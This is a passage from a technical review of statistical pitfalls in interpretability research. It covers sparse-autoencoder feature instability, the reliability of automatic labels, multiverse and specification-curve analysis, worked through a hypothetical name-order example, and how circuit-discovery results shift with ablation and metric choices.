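| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Rare features may explain part of the disagreement. Many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders were rarely active, and these matched poorly, which lowered the average.

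Good reconstruction does not guarantee consistent features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction with even 5 million tokens was only modestly worse than with 500 million.

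### From different dictionaries to different readings

These studies compare dictionaries and do not test how two prompts differ within one dictionary. Two dictionaries could share few features and still give the same overlap between an ABBA prompt and its BABA partner. The evidence is therefore stronger against claims about particular features, such as "the model uses feature 8,112 only for BABA", than against a reported overlap.

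There is still a reason to expect the overlap to vary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappear lie in roughly the same subspace in every run. The autoencoders seem to find the same subspace but divide it along different directions. To test whether this could cause the instability, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In such a plane, one seed might produce a single "name" direction and another "name 1" and "name 2", so the seed alone could determine which column of the split-feature table applies. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all unstable features arise this way.

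Suppose that in the Mary study, dictionaries A and B each have 16,384 features and differ only in their seed, while dictionary C has 65,536 features. The researcher computes the average Jaccard index over the 100 pairs, and each excess has a standard error of 0.01.

| Dictionary | ABBA and BABA | Paraphrases | Excess difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
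| C | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The researcher would report no detectable difference between the name orders using A alone, but a clear one using C alone. Much of C's low overlap also appears between paraphrases, so reporting only the raw overlap of 0.48 would exaggerate the effect of name order. Training dictionaries with several seeds at each size would show how much the excess varies by seed and whether it also depends on size.

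Checking which features produce the excess also helps. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features (those that reappear with other seeds) and unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features because those are active less often, but this still changed the model's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones. If the excess in dictionary C comes mainly from unstable features, it is weak evidence of a different route.

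### Features just above and below the cutoff

TopK autoencoders can turn a tiny difference in activations into a large difference in features. Suppose $k=2$ and the encoder gives three features scores of 5, 2.01 and 2.00 on one prompt, and 5, 2.00 and 2.01 on the other. TopK keeps the first and second features for the first prompt and the first and third for the second, so the Jaccard index is 1/3. Weighting the index by coefficient raises it only to about 0.55, because each feature TopK keeps has its full score as its coefficient. A ReLU autoencoder with the same scores would keep all three features for both prompts, giving a Jaccard index of 1 and a weighted index of about 0.998.

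An attribution graph estimates how much each feature in one layer affects each feature in another, and it normally includes only the features that are active before any intervention. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) set one active feature to zero in five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for adjacent layers. This changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in coefficients. In a ReLU pair, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%.

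Li then tested whether these changes affect the output, using subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Predictions that allowed features to enter and leave were much more accurate for the next layer's coefficients. But when Li put the predicted coefficients back into the model, their average error in predicting the effect on verb choice was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for predictions that kept the original set and 0.237 for predicting no effect at all. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the decoded activation changes by more than the real activation does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. This is one task on one small model, but it suggests that two feature lists can differ substantially while the model's computation hardly changes.

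The cutoff also affects comparisons between seeds. Li rewrote one autoencoder's graph using the features of another trained with a different seed. This recovered 85% of the graph (by squared size) when all the second autoencoder's features were available, but 47% when only its active features were. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the difference, while adding back a random 10% made up 11%.

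For each feature active in only one of the two Mary prompts, the researcher can therefore report its encoder score in the other prompt. A score just below the cutoff means that the prompts barely differ on that feature. The researcher can also check the overlap by recomputing it with a slightly higher and a slightly lower $k$.

### Does a differing feature affect the answer?

A feature can differ strongly between ABBA and BABA prompts yet have no influence on the prediction "Mary". *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that scores based only on activations and outputs generally don't determine what an intervention on a feature will do.

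Let $F(h)$ be the model's output as a function of the activation. Natural prompts show how $F$ varies across the activations they produce. Choose any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to all the differences between those activations, and any observed activation $h_1$. The function

$$F_\zeta(h)=F(h)+\zeta^\top(h-h_1)$$

has the same value as $F$ on every observed prompt, so every correlation or ranking computed from those prompts is the same for both. But adding an edit $\Delta$ to the activation changes $F_\zeta$ by $\zeta^\top\Delta$ more than it changes $F$. Unless the edit stays within the directions that the prompts explored, $\zeta^\top\Delta$ can be any number, so the observations leave both the size and the sign of the effect open.

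With access to the model, a researcher can settle this by computing the gradient $\nabla F$, the rate at which the output changes in each direction. Replacing feature $j$'s coefficient in an ABBA prompt $x$ with its value in the BABA prompt $y$ changes the output by about

$$\big(z_j(y)-z_j(x)\big)\,d_j^\top\nabla F(x).$$

Guo and colleagues removed single features in four models and compared the actual effects with predictions from gradients and from a linear probe. When removing a feature had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in only 17% to 35%. The probe read only the last token position, so it predicted no effect for features that were active only at earlier positions, which probably explains part of its poor score.

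In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by a discovery score barely changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues say they chose the example after their main analyses, using a rule that required a contrast in their favour. Because they disclosed this, readers can treat the example as an illustration and the aggregate results as the evidence. They also selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on a separate 1,755.

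In the Mary study, ranking the differing features by the formula above would put those most likely to affect the answer at the top. The formula is accurate only for small changes, so the researcher should confirm the top few by making the replacement on pairs not used in the ranking.

### How reliable are automatic labels?

Researchers usually label features automatically. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and a second model scores the explanation by trying to predict from it when the feature is active. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied parts of this process and checked whether the same features kept high scores. They measured reliability as

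$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. They interpret values below 0.5 as poor. These are the results for Pythia-160M with two scoring methods. In simulation, the second model predicts how active the feature is at each token, and in detection it picks out the passages that activate the feature.

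| What they varied | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Random draw of passages from the same source | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The ten features with the highest scores in one random draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores hid this because they stayed fairly stable while individual features moved up and down. The autoencoder's architecture accounted for at most 11% of the variance under any scoring method, so a difference in scores between two published dictionaries may only reflect a difference in scoring procedure.

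The study used one scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition. It measured the reliability of the scores, and the explanations themselves stayed similar across conditions in automatic text comparisons. It is therefore better evidence against using scores to choose which features to show than against the labels. A researcher who shows only features with a detection score above 0.8 may get a different list after drawing new passages. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw and reporting how stable the scores are, along with the text source, the number of passages and the explaining model.

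A high score doesn't mean that a feature will recur either. One of Paulo and Belrose's features was explained as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and had a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the second autoencoder was only about 0.10.

Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of passages that activate the feature. Support is stronger if the label also predicts the feature's activity on new passages, including ones that almost fit the label. For example, if the Mary researcher labels a feature "first name in a pair", they should check that it stays off for the second name.

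### Selecting features and then labelling them

Researchers often present a comparison by taking the ten features that differ most between the conditions, labeling them, and describing the ones that make sense. This selects features twice, first for large differences and then for labels that fit the hypothesis.

Suppose 500 features in dictionary A are active on enough of the Mary prompts to compare, and none really differs between the name orders. If the features are independent, the largest difference in either direction will average about 3.2 standard errors, and the top ten will typically all exceed about 2.3, which is enough for each to look significant in a single test.

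Next, the researcher labels the ten features. All ten are active on sentences about two people and a gift, so many labels will mention names, lists or giving, whether or not the feature differs between ABBA and BABA prompts. If 30% of such features would get a label that seems relevant to name order, the probability that at least one of the ten does is $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. The researcher can then write that the model uses a "second name in a list" feature for BABA prompts. The label describes what activates the feature in general text, so it provides no evidence about whether ABBA and BABA prompts differ, even though it appears to confirm that they do.

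The first selection can be handled in the same ways as the choice of layer, such as by using separate prompts or a corrected maximum, in this case over all 500 features. For the second, the researcher can add ten features that are active about as often but don't differ between conditions, shuffle all twenty, and have someone who doesn't know which are which judge whether each label concerns name order. If four of the differing features and three of the others have such labels, the labels add almost nothing to the case for a separate route, whereas counts of eight and one would add something. In either case, readers need to know the rule for choosing which features to show and how many other features met it.

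## Running every defensible analysis: multiverse and specification-curve methods

The remedies so far deal with one choice at a time. A researcher can correct for a search over 24 layers and still pick the similarity measure or the prompt set after seeing the results. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the readings. A specification curve plots those readings from smallest to largest and marks, below each one, the choices that produced it.

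### The procedure

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a guide to the method for researchers in any discipline. Adapted to instruments, the steps are:

1. State the claim and the estimand that every specification should share.
2. List the choices needed to get from the model's activations to a reading.
3. List the options for each choice, keep the defensible ones, and write down a reason for keeping or dropping each.
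4. Combine the options in every possible way, then remove combinations that are invalid or redundant.
5. Run all the remaining combinations, or a random sample if there are too many.
6. Display every reading with the choices that produced it.

Short and colleagues count a specification as defensible if a researcher could justify it to a reviewer as the only analysis in the paper. They separately ask whether specifications are equivalent, meaning interchangeable for the research question. Cosine similarity and CKA at layer 12 are both defensible, but they aren't equivalent, because adding the same vector to every activation can change cosine similarity but doesn't change CKA.

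The written reasons in step 3 let readers check and dispute each decision. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They left out one regression model designed for data with many zeros, partly because only 10% of the hurricanes had caused no deaths. They kept a regression on the logarithm of deaths because a well-cited paper on disasters had used it, although some statisticians discourage it.

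Step 4 is necessary because two sound options may not work together. Dictionaries A, B and C exist only for layer 12, so a specification that applies one of them to layer 24 is invalid. Computing CKA both before and after rotating the activations would be redundant, since rotation doesn't change it. Some combinations also fail when run, for instance because a model doesn't converge. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting these failures, which published papers usually omit.

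### Thirty-six specifications for the Mary prompts

Suppose the claim is that, at the last token position, swapping the names changes the residual stream more than rewording the prompt does. The researcher keeps these options:

| Choice | Options | Reason for keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | Cosine similarity, CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance | Earlier work uses all four |
| Layer rule | Layer 12 | Middle of the model |
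| | Layer 24 | Closest to the output |
| | Layer with the largest cosine excess on another 100 pairs (layer 17) | Can find a local difference without inflating it |
| Prompt set | Pairs whose outputs diverge by at most 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 (70, 100 or 140 pairs) | No limit is clearly right |

Four measures, three layer rules and three prompt sets make 36 specifications. The limit on divergence applies to rewordings as well as name swaps. The researcher leaves out the three dictionaries because they would be available under only one layer rule. The researcher can record the activations once for all 36 readings, so the multiverse takes little more compute than a single analysis. A multiverse of circuits takes more because each specification needs its own search.

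### Putting the measures on one scale

An excess of 0.02 in cosine distance is not comparable in size to an excess of 0.02 in Procrustes distance. Simonsohn and colleagues had a similar problem in their hurricane analysis, because one measure of a name's femininity was a rating from 1 to 11 and the other was male or female. In *Specification Curve*, an earlier version of the paper, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) put both results in additional deaths by calculating the average rating of the male names and of the female names, then taking the difference in predicted deaths between those two ratings.

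Activations have no natural unit like deaths, but the researcher can build a scale from two reference points. For each specification, let $D_{\text{swap}}$ be the dissimilarity between prompts that differ only in name order, and $D_{\text{para}}$ the dissimilarity between prompts that differ only in wording. Let $D_{\text{mis}}$ be the dissimilarity when each ABBA prompt faces the BABA prompt of a different, randomly chosen pair. The scaled excess is

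$$e=\frac{D_{\text{swap}}-D_{\text{para}}}{D_{\text{mis}}-D_{\text{para}}}.$$

It is 0 if swapping the names changes the activations as much as rewording does, and 1 if it changes them as much as switching to an unrelated pair. For cosine, CKA and RSA, the dissimilarity is one minus the score. Procrustes distance is already a dissimilarity, though the researcher should first scale the matrices to the same norm.

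If the three cosine distances at layer 17 with the 0.02 limit are 0.064, 0.040 and 0.160, the scaled excess is $0.024/0.120=0.20$. If the corresponding CKA distances are 0.112, 0.100 and 0.400, the scaled excess is $0.012/0.300=0.04$. The excess for cosine is twice that for CKA before scaling and five times that for CKA after scaling.

Dividing each excess by its standard error would also remove the units. The result is suitable for a significance test, but it doesn't measure the size of a difference, because the same excess gives a value ten times larger with 10,000 pairs than with 100. The scaled excess becomes unstable when $D_{\text{mis}}$ is close to $D_{\text{para}}$, because its denominator is then nearly zero, so the researcher should report the three raw values too.

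Results on a common scale may still estimate different quantities. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, require every specification to target the same estimand, or at least comparable ones, because otherwise a distance between two results may reflect a change of estimand.

### Which choice moves the answer

These are the invented results. Each cell gives the scaled excess at the 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 limits, in that order.

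| Measure | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.13, 0.15, 0.16 | 0.17, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 |
| CKA | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 |
| RSA | −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 | −0.03, −0.02, −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 | −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 |

Sorted from lowest to highest, the readings rise gradually from −0.03 to 0.07, jump to 0.13 and end at 0.22. All six readings above the jump use cosine similarity at layer 12 or 17. The seven readings below zero use the other three measures, and six of those seven readings come from layer 24.

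The reading depends most on the measure, averaging 0.13 for cosine similarity and between 0.00 and 0.03 for the others. The averages by layer are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.01, and those by prompt set are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06. But averages for one choice at a time don't show how the choices combine. For example, moving from layer 17 to layer 24 lowers the average cosine reading by 0.14 and the average Procrustes reading by 0.04.

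In *IPMAN*, Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) distinguish two ways to read a multiverse analysis. Readers can interpret each result together with the choices behind it, which the paper calls a specification-centric reading, or look only at the distribution of results, which it calls an estimate-centric reading. The paper cites a review by Modrák in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses took the estimate-centric approach. Density plots encourage this approach because they leave out the choices. A specification curve shows the choices but becomes illegible as their number grows. For example, the published curve for the hurricane multiverse showed only 250 of its 1,728 specifications.

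Linde and colleagues propose fitting a decision tree that predicts the result from the analysis choices, then pruning it to the branches that matter most. For the Mary prompts, two splits would capture most of the pattern. The first separates cosine similarity from the other measures, and the second splits the cosine readings into layer 24 and layers 12 and 17.

### What the median means

The median of the 36 readings is 0.03, and 29 of them are positive. Both figures depend on which specifications the researcher chose to include, because the specifications weren't sampled at random from a population of valid ones. So they don't show that the true difference is probably about 0.03, or that a positive difference is 81% likely. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss the mistake of drawing such conclusions under the name "illusion of probability", which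 they take from Hall and colleagues.

If the researcher replaced RSA and Procrustes distance with two measures that behaved exactly like cosine similarity, they would still have 36 specifications for the same activations, but the median would rise from 0.03 to 0.10.

Hall and colleagues recommend treating every result from a justified specification as possible, however rarely it occurs. For the Mary prompts, this gives a range from −0.03 to 0.22. Rohrer and colleagues concede that this approach usually doesn't appeal to researchers, who want a clearer answer. This approach also requires every specification to be justified, since one unjustified specification can widen the range.

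The median also ignores the uncertainty of each reading. Saraceno and Calcagnì represent each specification by a whole distribution and summarise the set by its barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to those in the set. With normal distributions and their suggested default distance, the quadratic Wasserstein distance, the barycentre's mean and standard deviation are the averages of the individual means and standard deviations. If the cosine readings have standard errors of 0.100, 0.083 and 0.070 at the three limits, the barycentre of the nine has a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. Adding more specifications doesn't make this summary look more precise, whereas it would if we treated the readings as independent observations.

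### From transparency to a joint test

The 2016 paper that introduced the name "multiverse analysis" used the method to make arbitrary choices visible. It reanalyzed the study by Durante and colleagues, discussed earlier, which had reported that fertility was linked to religiosity in opposite directions among single women and women in relationships. In the first of two samples, only 7 of 120 reasonable ways of processing the data gave a significant result. Rohrer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the paper, describe the method as mostly a tool for reflection and critique. Linde and colleagues note that the paper set no threshold for calling a result robust.

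Simonsohn and colleagues add a significance test for the whole curve, with the null hypothesis that there is no effect under any specification. They use resampling to find the distribution of curves under the null, because the specifications share data. In an experiment, they shuffle the randomly assigned labels, and they use a bootstrap when there was no random assignment.

The Mary study can reuse the relabelling from the layer test:

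1. Compute all 36 readings and summarise them by one statistic, such as the median.
2. Relabel the pairs by coin tosses, as in that test.
3. Recompute all 36 readings with these labels, keeping layer 17 fixed because separate prompts selected it.
4. Compute the same statistic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, count the relabellings whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one, and compute the p-value as before.

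Simonsohn and colleagues use three statistics: the median, the share of results with the more common sign, and the share that have that sign and are also significant. Suppose that five of the Mary readings are significant on their own in a one-sided test, all with cosine similarity, and that 1,999 relabellings give these results:

| Statistic | Observed | Relabellings at least as extreme | p-value |
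|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.03 | 459 | 0.23 |
| Readings with the more common sign | 29 of 36 | 1,099 | 0.55 |
| Significant positive readings | 5 of 36 | 159 | 0.08 |

Readings of the same prompts tend to be correlated, so lopsided splits are common even without a real difference. If the 36 readings were independent coin tosses, a split at least as lopsided as 29 to 7 would have a probability of about 0.0003. Simonsohn and colleagues found a stronger example in a job application experiment. Employers called back applicants with distinctively Black names less often in all 90 specifications, but the p-value for the sign was 0.125. Since they count ties as half, about a quarter of the shuffled data sets must also have given 90 results with the same sign. The other two statistics gave p-values below 0.002, because the effects were much larger than those in shuffled data.

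For the hurricane data, 37 of 1,728 specifications were significant, and a researcher who wanted to defend the original claim could have published any of them. At least 37 specifications were also significant in 425 of 500 shuffled data sets, giving a p-value of 0.85.

The joint test can also correct for individually unreliable specifications. In a simulation by Simonsohn and colleagues, five regressions each gave false positives more than 40% of the time because the data violated their assumptions. The joint test on the same regressions had a false-positive rate at or slightly above 5%.

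Researchers can also choose the statistic after seeing the results. A second finding in the job-application data was that a better CV helped Black applicants less. Its p-values were 0.030 for the median, 0.13 for the sign and 0.162 for the share of significant results, so a researcher could call the finding significant or not by choosing among them.

### Choosing one specification afterwards

Rejecting the joint null shows an effect under at least one specification, but not which one. Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, test the joint null, give a lower bound on how many specifications have an effect, and identify which ones. To identify them, they compute, for each specification, a p-value that accounts for all the others. A researcher can then choose a specification after seeing the results and still keep the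 false-alarm rate at 5%.

A simple version uses the corrected maximum from the layer test. The researcher takes the maximum over all 36 readings in each relabelling and compares every real reading, not just the largest, with these maxima. Suppose cosine similarity at layer 17 with the 0.05 limit is 3.1 standard errors above zero, and 17 of the 1,999 maxima are at least as large. Its adjusted p-value is $18/2000=0.009$. With the 0.02 limit, the same measure at the same layer is $0.20/0.083\approx2.4$ standard errors above zero, and its adjusted p-value is 0.07.

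This result is compatible with the higher p-values in the previous table, because one strong reading can raise the maximum while barely changing the median. The reading that passes also comes from the prompt set whose outputs may differ most, so the researcher should check whether name swaps shift the outputs more than rewordings do.

PIMAX also handles clustered data, such as several prompts from one template. It summarises each cluster, then randomly flips signs by cluster, so prompts from the same template share a flip. Vesely and Andreella developed it for regression models, so it would have to be adapted for CKA or RSA. An adjusted p-value also doesn't stop a researcher from choosing the estimand that gives the answer they prefer.

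### When the specifications answer different questions

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of a multiverse: criticising a study, persuading readers and drawing inferences. They object to the third mainly because the specifications often have different estimands, and so answer different questions. Those questions need not have the same answer, so variation among the results may reveal little about whether any one answer is robust.

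Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, shows how this can hide a real effect. He estimated how much more union members earn, using many combinations of control variables, and summarised the estimates by the robustness ratio:

$$\frac{\bar\tau}{\sqrt{\overline{SE^2}+SD_{\text{model}}^2}}.$$

Here $\bar\tau$ is the mean estimate, $\overline{SE^2}$ is the average squared standard error and $SD_{\text{model}}$ is the standard deviation of the estimates across specifications. By convention, a finding counts as robust if the ratio is at least 2. The ratio was 1.05, and one in five estimates was negative.

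The specifications mixed rival assumptions about occupation and industry. The analysis should control for occupation and industry if they affect both union membership and pay, but doing so removes part of the effect if union membership affects pay partly through them. Okubo grouped the specifications by causal assumption and found a positive, significant premium under all six assumptions that allowed an estimate. His conclusion depends on excluding a seventh assumption, under which no set of controls could identify the premium. His simulations also show the opposite error, in which a pooled multiverse passes the standard robustness checks while averaging over effects that differ by a factor of five.

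He splits the variance of the estimates into a part within each assumption and a part between assumptions. The Mary readings can be split the same way, with cosine similarity in one group and the three measures that ignore a shared shift in the other. About 66% of the variance lies between the groups, or 62% if the two groups count equally, so most of the spread comes from asking two different questions. The researcher should report two multiverses, one with nine readings from 0.04 to 0.22 for the question that includes a shared shift, and one with 27 readings from −0.03 to 0.06 for the question that excludes it.

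This reply works only if the researcher can tell which specifications belong together. For similarity measures, this is mostly clear from the formulas. Layers are harder because the excesses at layers 12 and 17 are strictly different quantities. Whether they count as answers to one question depends on how broad the claim is, since a claim about the whole model needs both excesses and a claim about layer 12 needs only the one measured there.

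Rohrer and colleagues see no problem with mixing estimands in a multiverse when the goal is to criticize a published study. If the study could plausibly have used any of the 36 specifications, the multiverse shows what else it might have reported.

### When people dispute the options

A multiverse can persuade readers only if they accept the analytic choices it includes. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over whether digital technology harms adolescents' well-being. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three data sets and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their choices, ran their own curve on the same data, and found a substantial association between social media use and poorer well-being among girls.

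Simonsohn and colleagues argue that their method shows whether two researchers disagree about which specifications are valid or merely reported different ones from the same valid set. They don't claim that it ends such disputes, but it sometimes makes them irrelevant. Critics of the hurricane study objected to its treatment of outliers and storm damage, but even with the original treatment of both, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the result non-significant.

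Researchers will have similar disputes about the options for activations. A researcher who thinks a shared shift is part of the route will reject a multiverse of CKA, RSA and Procrustes readings, however many it includes. Publishing the activations, or code that regenerates them, would let that researcher add cosine similarity without repeating the study.

### When weak options dilute good ones

Including every option that someone might defend can hide a real effect or exaggerate the uncertainty. In a job training study that Okubo re-examined, estimates of the effect on earnings ranged from about −\$8,500 to +\$1,700. The sign changed because some specifications omitted participants' earlier earnings. Under causal assumptions that treat earlier earnings as a confounder, the regression estimates were close to +\$1,000.

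The same could happen to the Mary study if the researcher added layer 1 at the last token. In GPT-2 small, information about name order reaches that token only in later layers, so a reading at layer 1 would probably miss it. Adding 12 such specifications would pull the median toward zero without providing any evidence about the later layers.

Researchers don't agree on how to remove weak analysis options. Auspurg proposed explicit rules for deciding which models are justified, and Okubo reports that only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications satisfied them in one political-science application. Auspurg was criticising a multiverse by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who replied that what counts as justified is disputed and that narrowing the set may remove uncertainty by assumption. Okubo thinks both sides are partly right, because rules about samples and estimators are easy to check but a rule about causes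 needs a causal claim that the data can't supply.

Analysts can also weight the specifications. Slez suggested giving more weight to regression models that fit the data better. Young objected that in Slez's own example one model received 94% of the weight, which amounts to selecting that model. Similarity measures don't make predictions about data, so they have no comparable measure of fit.

Unlike most social scientists, interpretability researchers can test each specification on a positive control and on a negative control, a prompt pair with no relevant difference. They could then drop the specifications that fail without using the Mary results to choose among them.

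### When the list itself comes after the results

A researcher can choose a multiverse after seeing the results, just as they can choose a single specification. The Mary researcher can form $15\times7\times7=735$ different multiverses from the 36 specifications, including the full one, by keeping at least one option for each choice. Plausible reasons for excluding options can lead to different medians. If one researcher drops cosine similarity because a large shared component can inflate it, the remaining 27 readings have a median of 0.02. If another drops layer 24 because the predicted token dominates it, CKA because it is biased in wide activations, and RSA because it uses only ranks, the remaining 12 readings have a median of 0.095.

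Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that no list is complete and that researchers often think of new options after seeing the curve, but argue that it is harder to select a whole family of analyses without readers noticing than to select one. That seems right for large families, but the example shows that dropping a few options can be enough. Rohrer and colleagues add that researchers may leave a multiverse out of the paper if it doesn't support the main claim.

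One remedy is to have someone without a stake in the result write the list. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) proposes collecting the options from a group of researchers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), an AI agent that did not write the original paper lists the specifications, which are then screened against validity criteria. The method of inference is also fixed before anything is estimated. For the Mary study, the researcher could describe the model and the claim to several colleagues and ask them to list measures, layer rules and prompt sets, before showing anyone the 36 readings.

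## Circuit discovery under varied analysis settings

To find a circuit for each name order in the Mary study, the researcher has to intervene in the model many times and check which interventions affect the answer. Two such searches with different settings can return very different circuits for the same prompts.

### What a search needs

Most methods look for important edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. A typical search has five steps:

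1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted prompt that has a different answer. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" should end in "John".
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace what one edge carries. Researchers call this an ablation. The replacement can be zero, the average over many prompts (mean ablation) or the value from the corrupted prompt (resample ablation).
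3. Measure the change in the output with an evaluation metric. This could be the probability of "Mary", the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output, or the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
4. Average over the prompts and keep the edges that score above a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges.
5. Ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the model's behaviour remains. This is the circuit's faithfulness.

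The search method determines how the researcher gets the scores in steps 2 and 3. The ACDC method ablates edges one at a time, working backward from the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, which is much faster but approximate. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several points between the original and corrupted prompts.

### Changing one setting at a time

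Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether changing the corrupted prompts and the metric changed which attention heads seemed important. One of their tasks used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 45. They corrupted the "45" either by replacing it with "01" or by adding random noise to its vector. With probability as the metric, replacement identified three helpful heads and noise identified seven, with only two in common.

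Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. In the Mary task, the heads that copy the right name to the output normally give it 58% of their attention. With noise added, they gave 26% to that name and 21% to the other name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend replacing tokens where possible.

The heads researchers find also depend on which token they corrupt. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they missed at least two of the three name-copying heads. When they replaced the first two names with random ones, they usually found all three, but none of the heads in layers 7 and 8 that determine which name is copied.

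Using probability as the metric can hide heads that push against the right answer. After corruption, the average probability of the right name was 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant lowering the probability by at least 0.027. They therefore missed a head that lowered it by 0.022, but detected that head when they used logit difference instead.

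Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied the last of the five steps. They listed six choices that define an ablation and found that no two of seven earlier studies made the same six choices. The circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When they retested it with other reasonable ablations, it scored above 100% or below 0%.

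Even the order of averaging changed the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. If the researcher instead computes a percentage for each prompt first, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

The circuit also scored consistently higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. That might mean GPT-2 small handles the two orders differently and the circuit describes one of them better. But Miller and colleagues didn't compare the gap with a paraphrase baseline, and the percentage depends on the full model's logit difference, which may vary with name order.

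Miller and colleagues' clearest example uses a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its mechanism is known. One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the edge appears unnecessary. Three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined with the same kind of ablation the methods used. Changing the ablation therefore changes the estimand, so using more prompts won't make the two answers agree.

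Trying many settings and keeping the most faithful circuit may not avoid the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this kind of selection on 1,680 circuits from four search methods, 14 tasks and 30 random seeds. Even between circuits of the same size from the same method, the more faithful one was sometimes worse.

### Treating a circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe circuit discovery in statistical terms. Let $S(e,x,x_{\text{corr}})$ be the effect of ablating edge $e$ on prompt $x$ with corrupted prompt $x_{\text{corr}}$. The search is trying to learn the average effect over all prompts of that kind,

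$$\mu_e=\mathbb E\big[S(e,x,x_{\text{corr}})\big],$$

and estimates it from a sample. A selection rule then turns the estimates into a list of edges.

In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. The EAP estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, so sampling error can easily determine whether the circuit includes an edge whose true effect is within about 10% of the threshold.

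Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the circuit search with EAP-IG each time. Across three models and three tasks, circuits found from different resamples for the same model and task had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. One of the tasks had no paraphrases, so these averages don't show that rewording matters less than resampling.

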